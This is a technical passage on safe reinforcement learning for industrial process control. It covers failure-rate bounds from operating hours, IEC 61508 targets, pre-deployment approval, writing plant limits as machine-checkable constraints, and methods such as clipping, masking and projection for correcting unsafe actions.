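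Constrained algorithms can also fail on problems with no randomness. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) tested five of them on industrial planning problems that a conventional optimiser can solve while meeting every constraint. In five of the eight problems in the main results, every algorithm finished with some violations, though in a battery-storage problem four of the five had almost none. Another problem required switching generators on and off under minimum run and rest times, like those of the example boiler, and the only algorithm that finished without violations ran the system at nearly three times the optimal cost. Results were better on other problems, including an inventory problem where no algorithm broke a constraint. Better tuning might have improved the poor results, so they are evidence only about current algorithms.

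### How many clean hours are enough

One reply is that engineers can simply test the finished policy for long enough. Suppose it fails in any given hour with probability r. The chance of n hours in a row without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

which falls to 5% when rn = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n clean hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

r ≤ 3/n

If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. The true rate may be far below the bound, but we can't establish that from the test record alone.

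In a trial described by Yokogawa (2023), a learned controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for 840 consecutive hours. If nothing failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840, or 0.0036 an hour, so the trial would be compatible with a failure every 280 hours, or about 12 days. According to Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine*, the system remains in use at the plant. Four years without a failure, about 35,000 hours, would lower the bound to 0.000086 an hour, or one failure every 16 months.

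Safety engineers work with much lower rates. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure at each level for functions that operate continuously or more than about once a year. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the 3/n rule to calculate how many failure-free hours would show, with 95% confidence, that a function's failure rate is below the upper limit of each range.

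| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Even level 1, the lowest level, requires almost nine times as many operating hours as four failure-free years provide. Thirty-four plants could collect those hours in one year, but only if they were effectively identical.

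As Lundteigen explains, a control function comes within the scope of functional safety if safety depends on its continuous operation. The rates in the table therefore apply to a policy that alone keeps a plant from a dangerous limit. They don't apply to a policy that chooses setpoints on a plant with an independent trip system, because that policy is not a safety function. Engineers must instead prove that the trip system is reliable enough.

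Ladkin adds that the standard sets numerical targets only for complete safety functions, including their hardware. For software by itself, it prescribes development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the software still inherits a reliability requirement, because the function can't be more reliable than the software it depends on.

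Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. A learned system has no explicit specification beyond its training data, and reviewers can't check its code line by line as they would a conventional program's. A new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Voting on its seventh part closed on 13 November 2026, and according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* page, that part revises the guidance on using past operation as evidence.

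Testing in simulation is much faster than testing on a real site. The gas platform simulator would run 300,000 hourly steps in about 40 minutes. But the bound would then apply only to the failure rate in the simulator, which omits parts of how the real platform behaves.

### What the 3/n bound assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and get an integrity level from a formula. They warn that this generally won't work, because the conditions the formula requires rarely hold.

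For a record of past operation to predict future reliability, future conditions must be identical to those in the record, not just similar. For example, software may have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. A record from normal use contains no such inputs, so it cannot show that the software will fail whenever they occur. In another example, a developer had assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but when they switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. On a plant, a trial in January and February is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in a July heatwave, and a trial with a clean heat exchanger is weak evidence of how it will perform with a fouled one. Retraining changes the software itself, so strictly speaking, a policy that retrains every night has no operating record the next morning.

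The bound also assumes that the hours are independent and have the same chance of failure. Neither is true of a plant, because hot hours tend to follow one another, and an hour with the example tank at 84 °C is more dangerous than an hour at 60 °C. It might be better to count the separate occasions on which the tank came near its limit than to count all 35,000 hours. If this happened 20 times in four years, the upper bound on the chance of failure is roughly 3/20, or 15%, per approach.

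Somebody must also have noticed every failure. Ladkin includes failures that other events masked, which matters a great deal on a site that already has guards. If a trip, an operator or an enforcement layer was active during the 840 hours, the clean record may be good evidence that the policy and its guards work in combination, but it can't justify removing any of the guards. To learn about the policy alone, engineers would have to log every correction. Ten corrections in 840 hours would mean that the policy issued an unacceptable command about every three and a half days, even though the plant never left its limits.

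### Approval before deployment

*DEPLOY-RL* uses experience with many earlier policies to evaluate a new one, and it concentrates the simulated tests where they are most informative. It reports trials on a proprietary simulator of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant.

The procedure starts from a stress distribution, a list of conditions the policy must handle and how likely each is. The researchers used 70% normal conditions and 30% stressed ones. On the paper machine, the stresses were sensor noise, delay and drift. The chemical plant had 21 standard disturbances, along with noise and sticking valves. Each simulated run gets a score of

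f = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·CVaR + 0.2·t/H)

where v is the violation rate, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and t/H is the time the plant takes to recover as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of runs. A violation rate of 10% subtracts only 0.05 from the score, so a run can break limits and still pass.

The procedure tests a policy in simulated conditions, which it chooses one at a time. It favours conditions that are likely under the stress distribution and for which the predicted score is uncertain and close to 0.8. A neural network then turns a summary of the results into a risk score p between 0 and 1.

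The network can be wrong, so the procedure adds a margin. The researchers took 500 other policies whose safety they had measured separately and calculated the network's error on each. For a safe policy the error is zero, and for an unsafe one it is 1 − p, which is large if the network mistook the policy for a safe one. They ranked the errors and took the 451st smallest, about 90% of the way up, as the margin q. The decision rule is

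- deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05
- reject if p > 0.05
- abstain otherwise, and leave the plant to a conventional controller.

This technique is called conformal risk control. It guarantees that

P(the procedure approves the policy and the policy is unsafe) ≤ 0.10

The guarantee covers all candidates, not just the approved ones. If the procedure approved only 20 of every 100 candidates, half of those 20 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

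The guarantee also assumes that the new policy and the 500 tested policies are like random draws from the same pool. Engineers violate this assumption if they train fifty policies and submit the one with the best simulated return. The runs that measure whether the 500 policies are safe must also be separate from the runs used to search for failures and train the network, and the network must stay fixed afterwards.

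In the tests, 4.4% of the policies that the procedure approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 alternatives in the main comparison. The procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies, and that alternative on 79.8%. When the researchers adjusted all the methods to decide on 85% of cases, the lead shrank, with wrong approvals at 4.8% for the procedure and 7.2% for the strongest competitor, a simpler search near the failure boundary. Removing the option to abstain had the largest effect, raising wrong approvals to 16.4%.

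In the same comparison, the failure figure for unscreened policies was 29.4% with a standard learning algorithm and 14.2% with a version that adds a Lagrangian constraint, so the constraint cut the figure by about half. Conventional controllers also had failures under these stresses, with figures of 22.3% for PID control and 11.2% for a cautious form of model predictive control. A similar controller takes over when the procedure abstains, so falling back does not guarantee safety either.

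These results come from simulation and depend heavily on the stress distribution being right. Wrong approvals rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from that distribution by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. The researchers recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it calculates actions that nobody carries out, before giving it control.

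### What a 5% failure rate leaves to do

A correctly approved policy may still fail in one run out of twenty. A run on the simulated paper machine lasts eight hours, so at three runs a day, a policy with this maximum permitted failure rate would fail about once a week, or 0.006 times an hour. That is around 600 times the upper end of the failure range for safety integrity level 1. The comparison is rough, because a run can fail by scoring low without any accident, and the stress distribution contains more problems than an ordinary week. But these differences are too small to account for the gap.

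An enforcement layer can narrow the gap because it acts on each command. If the policy makes a dangerous request 0.006 times an hour and the layer misses one such request in a thousand, the combined rate is

0.006 × 0.001 = 0.000006 an hour

which is within level 1. Demonstrating that rate by watching the plant would take 500,000 clean hours, or 57 years. Demonstrating that the layer misses fewer than one request in a thousand takes 3,000 dangerous requests without a miss, and engineers can generate those on a test bench. Ladkin notes that protective functions that return to a fixed starting state after each use often satisfy the independence condition, which a policy running a plant for months does not. The test requests must resemble the ones the policy will really make, though, and the multiplication is valid only if the policy and the layer fail independently. If both read the same faulty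 temperature sensor, the policy may overheat the tank at exactly the moment when the layer sees nothing to correct.

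## Writing a plant's limits as rules a machine can check

An enforcement layer may miss fewer than one dangerous request in a thousand, but that rate applies only to dangers that somebody wrote a rule for. To write a rule that a machine can check, people have to express what they know about the plant as inequalities, which can take more work than it seems.

### What a rule looks like

In the cooling trials that DeepMind, Google and Trane ran, a simple action constraint could be

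a₁ ≤ 42

where a₁ is the temperature setpoint of one chiller in °F. The program can guarantee this limit by never sending a higher setpoint. A simple state constraint could be

max(o₁, …, o_T) ≤ 45

where o₁ to o_T are a temperature sensor's readings over the next T steps. Luo and colleagues designed their program to respect such limits only on the condition that its predictions of those readings were correct, and a change in the weather can make them wrong.

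Some action constraints also need a measurement. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of a command to switch on the heater in a mixing tank, which is acceptable when the tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. The check requires no prediction, but a checker that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart. They tested four language models on 15 such pairs of cases. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell which case was safe, even when given the rules. With the state added, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15, as expected, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Each such rule therefore needs a live sensor reading and can fail whenever the sensor does.

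### The chiller trials

Luo and colleagues ran trials for three months at each of their two sites. The learned program and Trane's existing rules controlled each plant on alternate days. They discarded the two hours after each handover, so that the previous controller's effects would not distort the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

At one site, the 12 values that the program chose included a water temperature between 40 and 52 °F for each of three chillers, a flow of 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute for the water that carries heat to the cooling towers, and the number of chillers, pumps and towers to run. The researchers, Trane and the facility managers wrote 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints. The method resembled one that Google had described in 2018 for its own data centres, but with more equipment to control and many more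 limits. Every five minutes, the program went through these steps:

1. It built candidate actions one value at a time and discarded any that broke an action constraint along the way. Even a coarse grid, with four settings for each continuous value, contains about 10 million combinations. The constraints cut this to around 100,000, and the program kept at most that many. Most candidates were close to the current settings.
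2. Ten neural networks predicted 25 numbers for each candidate. These were the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest reading, over the same period, of each sensor that had a limit. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, so the spread of their predictions gave a rough measure of uncertainty.
3. It dropped every candidate whose pessimistic prediction broke a limit. For an upper limit u, a candidate survived only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α was set to 1.
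4. It usually chose the surviving candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explored, picking at random among promising candidates and favouring those on which the networks disagreed.
5. If no candidate survived, it handed control back to Trane's rules.

Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the pessimistic prediction is 44.9 and the program keeps the candidate. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the pessimistic prediction is 45.2 and the program drops the candidate.

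A margin of one standard deviation is thin. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve and σ measured them correctly, a candidate that only just passed the test would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The ten networks also learned from the same data, so a fault in the data could make all their predictions wrong without making them differ. This was acceptable for the chiller plants because small violations of the state constraints were tolerable, but it would not be acceptable for a reactor's temperature limit.

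The program met the state constraints most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. It saved the most energy in cooler weather and at low cooling loads, when the equipment had spare capacity and the program had more options. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which saved more power in the chillers than it added in the towers. The trials were too short to determine how much each part of the method contributed.

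### When the rules are wrong

The facility managers could look at a situation and say whether it broke a rule, but they had never had to list all the rules in advance. Some of those rules were also complicated. One had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a measured temperature and the other letters are a mixture of measurements and values that the manager chose. If h₁ is below l₁ and l₂ is below h₂, the expression inside the brackets falls in a straight line from l₁ to h₁ as o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂. The formula then adds 3 degrees and caps the result at h₃. If o₁ happens to be the outdoor temperature, a manager might simply call this "colder water on hot days".

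Conflicting rules were easy to notice. At some control steps the program had no candidates left, and the researchers traced this to constraints that no action could satisfy together. The same can happen with the boiler from the earlier example. If the policy starts it with the tank at 70 °C, the tank reaches 82 °C after two hours. The minimum run time requires a third hour, which would heat the tank to 88 °C, but the temperature limit of 85 °C requires the boiler to stop, so no action satisfies both rules. The engineers can decide in advance which rule takes priority, or add a rule against starting the boiler when the tank is above 67 °C, since three hours of heating add 18 °C.

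Over-strict rules are harder to spot because the plant keeps running. Luo and colleagues found some by comparing their program's decisions with those of Trane's old controller. Several times, the new constraints stopped the program from doing something that the old controller had done. Some state constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers and Trane relaxed these rules one by one, which took a long time. A disagreement with the old controller doesn't always mean that the new rule is too strict, because the old controller may have been doing something it shouldn't.

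*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows how much trouble one badly placed limit can cause. In the study's simulated distillation column, a language model, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, proposed new purity targets every five minutes. A checking program simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and blocked it if it broke any of nine limits. The main product's normal purity target was 0.99, and one limit prohibited purity above 0.99. After some disturbances, the column settled less than 0.001 above its target, which was enough to break the limit. This accounted for 534 of the 590 blocks. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the checker rejected the normal target and had no earlier target to use instead.

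The checker also helped in 318 of the 590 cases, where it replaced an off-target proposal with the normal target. But in 221 cases it replaced the normal target with itself, and in the other 51 it ended the run. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the target, the limits and the rule for accepting proposals together. Reviewing each limit separately would probably have missed the problem, since 0.99 was a sensible number in both places.

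A missing rule gives no such sign. The program always has candidates left, and comparing it with the old controller may not help if the old controller never did the dangerous thing. People find a missing rule by thinking of it beforehand or by seeing what happens without it. In the chiller trials, either the researchers or Trane could switch the program off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. This safeguard was useful because an experienced operator may sense that an action is wrong before anyone can say which rule it breaks.

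### Correct rules and bad readings

A correct rule can still fail because of the sensor readings it receives. Luo and colleagues found sensors with missing data, physically implausible values, sudden jumps and readings that never changed. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. If an upper limit is 45 °F but the sensor reports in °C, water at 20 °C (68 °F) passes the check, and the rule will almost never trigger. A sensor stuck at 44 °F would also keep the rule from triggering.

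Sensor drift is less obvious. When only one chiller runs, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared pipe downstream should read nearly the same. The researchers found that the two readings could drift apart, then jump when somebody recalibrated one of the sensors. At times, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the pipe sensor read 43 °F. The 45 °F limit applied to the pipe, and the program learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit.

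This saved energy but depended on the fault. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, and the program would break the limit until it learned the new relationship. An action constraint capping the setpoint at 45 °F would have prevented this, but it would have been too strict for as long as the sensor was wrong.

Automatic checks caught many of the faults, and the program could fill a short gap in the data with a recent reading. The researchers discovered other faults only by watching the program closely or finding that the site had switched it off. One trigger for an automatic switch-off was a violation larger than the agreed tolerance.

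### The two-hour rule

To protect the chillers from frequent switching, one constraint allowed them to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. This rule is easy to check but hard to plan around, because switching a chiller off safely required predicting whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, and the program's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller that seems unnecessary at eleven o'clock may be needed by noon, when it still can't be restarted under the rule.

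Most of the program's other decisions needed a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers therefore wrote a rule, based on expert knowledge and past data, to choose how many chillers to run, rather than train the networks to forecast two hours ahead for that one decision. The learned part of the program chose everything else except the order in which chillers start. The researchers left that to the existing system because the order could change only every few weeks.

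Trying to meet one constraint showed, in effect, that the learned program was unsuited to that decision. The savings of 9% and 13% therefore came from learned and hand-written control combined.

### Looking for missing rules in hazard studies

The most direct way to find a missing rule is to ask systematically what could go wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, as working backward from losses to safety constraints. For each command, analysts ask whether it could lead to harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short.

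For the example boiler, the loss might be a scalded person and the hazard a tank above 85 °C. The existing rules cover an "off" command that comes before the minimum run time is over. But if the network is down, the "off" command might not arrive, and the boiler would keep heating. This suggests adding a rule that the local controller must switch the boiler off after a certain time without a command.

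In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to learned policies, whose reasoning analysts can't inspect. Their example is a delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divide its mission into phases and test the policy in each phase with wind, sensor noise and slow actuators. The conditions in which the policy stays safe then become operating limits for a monitor to check during flight. Because these limits come from tests, RL-STPA offers no formal guarantee.

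STPA takes a lot of expert time, and people have mostly used it where lives are at stake. Interest in giving some of the work to language models is growing, but the evidence doesn't yet support letting them do it without human supervision. Process plants commonly use a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) concludes that automated HAZOP studies still need better prompts, specialised training and stronger reasoning to become reliable.

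### Extracting rules from plant documents

Many rules are already written down. A control narrative, for example, describes in prose how a plant should behave. It might include the rule that acid may flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun et al., 2025) presents a system built at the automation company ABB that uses a language model to turn such narratives into control logic. On ten realistic but artificial narratives, the system set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly and invented or missed a value in the other five cases.

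That is an error rate of only 3%, but a plant has many limits. If the errors were independent, a set of 24 limits, as in the chiller trials, would have about an even chance of containing at least one error. Engineers therefore still have to check the result, which the researchers estimate takes a median of 43 minutes per section of a narrative. Their claimed time saving of around 95% excludes this checking, because handwritten logic needs it too. The test narratives had also been reviewed first, whereas real ones can be vague, inconsistent or incomplete. If a narrative omits a limit, even a perfect translation will lack it.

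Engineers may also start from the wrong document. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an attempt by the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova to recover a gas turbine's control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. A model that reads images took about three hours on four high-end processors, and only about half of the connections it extracted were right. The problem emerged late, partly because single pages had looked plausible. The team then asked the controls engineers and learned that the software used to write the logic could export it as a structured file. Their program read that file in under ten seconds. An outside company may not get such a file from the manufacturer, but asking takes little effort.

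Even with good documents, the relevant facts tend to be scattered. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that searching text alone often misses the relationships between pieces of equipment, control logic and operating modes. Somebody therefore has to assemble the rules in one place and keep them up to date. Luo and colleagues put theirs in a configuration file for each site. In *ADMITBench* (2026), Misra, Vyas and colleagues describe a system for judging advice from language models. It keeps each plant's limits, procedures and levels of authority in a versioned profile, separate from the checking code, so a new plant should need a new profile but not a new program. An action that fails a mandatory check can't make up for it by doing well on another, whereas a policy can earn enough reward to cover a penalty. Misra and colleagues stress that people write the judgements in the profile and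 other people need to review them.

### Learning the rules from logs

Researchers have also tried to infer limits from records of safe operation. If a skilled operator repeatedly passes up a more profitable action, something probably forbids it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a model of how the system responds and uses it to generate behaviour close to the expert's that would have earned more. It treats this behaviour as evidence of what is forbidden. The method needs no recorded violations, which is valuable because nobody wants to cause violations on a real plant. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also learned from fixed data.

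However, it relies on demonstrations that are close to optimal, and a plant's old controller usually isn't. In the chiller trials, Trane's rules kept the water from the cooling towers at a fixed temperature setpoint, although colder water would have saved energy. A method that assumed the old controller was optimal would have concluded that colder water was forbidden, ruling out one of the improvements the learned program found.

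The same log can also fit several rules. If the example tank never goes above 80 °C in the records, the limit may be 80 °C, or it may be 85 °C with a cautious operator, or the operator may have been limiting the boiler's running time. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that inference methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations likely. But that set will leave out any rule that made no difference in the recorded period, even if the rule matters greatly in an emergency.

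A learned rule can also become wrong when the equipment changes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, under idealised conditions, these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not the failure itself. For the example boiler, the learned rule would forbid a start above 67 °C as well as a tank above 85 °C, because a three-hour run from any higher starting temperature must end above 85 °C. The 67 °C limit is correct only for a boiler that heats the tank by 6 °C an hour. If the owner installs one that heats it by 8 °C an hour and keeps the learned rule, a permitted start at 67 °C takes the tank to 91 °C.

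## Correcting one action at a time

Once engineers have written a plant's limits as inequalities, the enforcement layer has to replace each forbidden action with a permitted one. The simplest methods use only the current state s and the policy's action a. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the limits permit in state s. Each method searches for an action a′ in A(s), but the methods differ in how they select a′ and how much information about A(s) they require.

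### Four corrections

Clipping moves each value to the nearest end of its permitted range. For a value aᵢ with lower limit lᵢ and upper limit uᵢ,

a′ᵢ = min(max(aᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ)

A heater with a range of 0 to 70 kW would receive 70 kW when the policy requests 80. The same formula enforces a rate limit of R per step if the range at step t runs from a′ₜ₋₁ − R to a′ₜ₋₁ + R, where a′ₜ₋₁ is the last command that reached the equipment. The layer must measure the change from that command, not from the policy's last request. Otherwise it would allow a forbidden jump on the second attempt, because two identical requests in a row look like no change.

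Masking removes forbidden choices before the policy selects one. It suits policies that give each option on a list a probability. The mask sets the probability of every forbidden option to zero and rescales the rest:

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), summed over all b in A(s)

If a policy gives "low", "medium" and "high" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rules forbid "low", masking raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The mask at the ETA Research Factory worked on a similar list of actions. Masking changes the probabilities inside the policy, so it can't be added to a policy that outputs only a finished action. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis on obstacle avoidance, therefore uses "postprocessing" only for replacement and projection.

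Replacement leaves a permitted action alone and swaps a forbidden one for an action already known to be safe:

a′ = a if a is in A(s), and ψ(s) otherwise

Here ψ(s) is usually the output of a fallback controller or a random pick from A(s). It need not resemble what the policy requested.

Projection chooses the permitted action closest to the request, normally by minimising the squared distance:

a′ = the x in A(s) that minimises ‖x − a‖²

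If every limit concerns a single value, projection gives the same answer as clipping. The two differ when a limit ties several values together.

| Correction | What it needs to know | What it computes at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A range for each value, plus the last command for rate limits | Two comparisons per value |
| Masking | Which of all the options are permitted, and the policy's probabilities | One check per option |
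| Replacement | Whether the request is permitted, and one safe action | One check, plus the safe action if needed |
| Projection | The whole permitted set as inequalities, and a measure of distance | The solution of an optimisation problem |

### Two heaters on one supply

Suppose two heaters can each use up to 70 kW but share a 100 kW supply. The policy outputs 80 kW for the first and 50 kW for the second. Clipping each value to the 70 kW limit gives 70 and 50 kW, a total of 120 kW, which still overloads the supply.

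Projection solves a small problem:

minimise (x₁ − 80)² + (x₂ − 50)²

subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 70, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 70 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100

The request exceeds the supply by 30 kW. Projecting it onto the supply limit takes 15 kW from each heater, leaving 65 kW and 35 kW, which are also within the heaters' individual limits. Clipping first and then projecting would give 60 kW and 40 kW, which is also permitted but further from the request.

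"Closest" depends on how the engineers measure distance. If a kilowatt taken from the second heater counted four times as heavily in the sum of squares, the projection would give 56 and 44. The choice of measure matters even more when an action mixes units, as it did at the chiller plants, where one value was a temperature and another a flow in gallons a minute. Without sensible scaling, the projection might change a temperature by several degrees to avoid a trivial change in flow.

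The other two corrections also work here, but less neatly. A fallback controller that always splits the supply equally would replace the request with 50 kW for each heater. A mask needs a list of options. If each heater could be set to 0, 35 or 70 kW, the mask would remove three of the nine combinations. The largest remaining total would be 70 kW, leaving 30 kW of the supply unused. Finer settings reduce the waste but lengthen the list. Ten heaters with eight settings each have more than a billion combinations.

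If both heaters are running at 40 kW and each can also change by at most 15 kW per step, the earlier answer of 65 and 35 is no longer permitted, because the first heater can only reach 55. Clipping the policy's original action to the rate limits gives 55 and 50, which together exceed the supply limit by 5 kW. Projecting it with all the limits included gives 55 and 45.

At the next step, another machine starts up and leaves only 60 kW for the heaters. The rate limit lets them drop only to 40 and 30 kW, a total of 70 kW, so no action satisfies both limits and the projection has no solution. If the rate limit only reduces wear and an overload would trip the supply, engineers would presumably relax the rate limit.

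### Comparing the corrections in simulation

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking, replacement and projection on two simulated balancing tasks. In one, a motor keeps a pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. The researchers used four standard learning algorithms, one of them in two versions, and trained each combination ten times.

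Every correction used the same set of permitted actions. The researchers first computed a set of states from which some action could always keep the system safe, as long as disturbances stayed within assumed bounds. They then permitted only actions that kept the system inside that set. As the theory predicts, no corrected policy broke a safety limit. On the quadrotor, uncorrected policies trained with two of the algorithms, TD3 and SAC, had violation rates of about 95%.

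The trained quadrotor policies scored as follows. Scores closer to zero are better, and the percentage is the share of steps on which the correction changed the action.

| Learning algorithm | Random safe replacement | Fallback replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
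| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) |

Random replacement did best on average, though not with every algorithm. Masking was less consistent, with the best score for TD3 (−0.16) and the worst for continuous PPO (−0.43). The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the correction changed an action. With discrete PPO, the penalty cut the share of steps that projection corrected from 46% to 2% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.24, but it made little difference with SAC.

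Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection in this setting. It was complicated to implement and intervened more often than replacement. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the program needed a backup anyway. Projection also tends to put the action on the edge of the permitted set, which can leave few permitted actions at the next step. For example, if the policy for a tank with an adjustable heater kept outputting full power, projection would repeatedly reduce it only to the highest power that the temperature limit permits. The tank would soon sit at exactly 85 °C, with no room for error. The researchers suggest projecting to a point somewhat inside the edge. They add that projection may be the best choice for engineers who already have a suitable optimisation model of their system.

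This advice may not carry over to an industrial plant. In both tasks, the best place to be is the balance point, far from the limits, so a random safe action does little harm. A plant often earns most when it runs close to a limit, and operators would be unhappy with an enforcement layer that replaced a slightly excessive request with random heater settings. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which a fallback action outperformed random replacement. The benchmark also trained each policy with its correction already in place, so its results provide little evidence about which correction to put around a finished policy, where staying close to the request is a clear advantage.

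The 2022 masking method for continuous actions rescales the policy's full range to fit the permitted one. If the full range is 0 to 100 kW and the permitted range is 20 to 80, a request for 30 becomes 38, even though 30 was allowed. This mask is not a safety filter, because it changes safe actions too, and the policy has to learn with it in place. It also can't represent a shared limit, such as the one on the two heaters, because it gives each value its own range.

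Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed that restriction. One of their masks scales each action towards the centre of the permitted set, which can have any convex shape (one without dents or holes). They tested three masks against random replacement on four simulated tasks. On two quadrotor tasks, the methods scored about the same. On a navigation task, replacement scored −60 and the masks scored between −20 and 19. On a walking robot, replacement scored 235 and the two masks tested there scored 1,942 and 1,444, though the scores varied widely between runs.

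The walking robot had a limit on the combined output of its six joints, similar to the heaters' shared supply limit. Only about 8% of the combinations within the joints' individual ranges respect that limit, compared with 84% for the two heaters. Random replacement would therefore override most of an untrained policy's requests with unrelated actions, which probably explains why the policy learned so little. Training with the fastest mask took about 1.6 times as long as training without a correction, compared with 2.5 times for replacement and 2.7 times for the mask that scales actions towards the centre. The third mask, which reshapes the policy's probabilities directly, took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out of the walking results. They also assume that the permitted set can be computed, which they acknowledge can be a major challenge.

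*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) shows that projection makes training harder because many forbidden actions lead to the same permitted one. With the two heaters, requests for 80 and 50, for 90 and 60, and for 66 and 36 all become 65 and 35. All three earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that the third request was almost permitted. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

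The researchers tested such remedies on four simulated tasks, including one that involved balancing a building's temperature against its electricity cost. Penalties often helped, but too large a penalty made the pendulum policy much worse. With a remedy added, building the projection into the policy could match or beat the simpler arrangement, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The way the policies were trained may therefore partly explain projection's poor results in 2022.

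Neither later study compared projection with replacement, so the 2022 ranking of those two has still not been properly retested. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites that ranking as evidence that replacement performs best. For a finished policy on a plant, the form of the limits is probably a better basis for choosing a method than the ranking. Clipping is enough for separate limits, projection suits shared limits that engineers can write as simple inequalities, and replacement requires the least knowledge of the permitted set.

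### OptLayer on an industrial robot arm

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), a paper by IBM researchers, describes an early use of projection on real industrial equipment. A projection step sat between a neural network and a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Ten times a second, the network computed how far to turn each joint, and the projection found the closest set of turns that met every constraint.

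Most of the work lay in rewriting physical limits as limits on the turn. If a joint may move at no more than 180 degrees a second, it may turn by at most 18 degrees in a tenth of a second, so a speed limit becomes a rate limit on position. Limits on position, speed and torque gave 36 constraints for the six joints. Another 20 prevented collisions between the arm, the obstacle and the surroundings. When two objects came within a distance d_M of each other, the gap d between them could shrink no faster than

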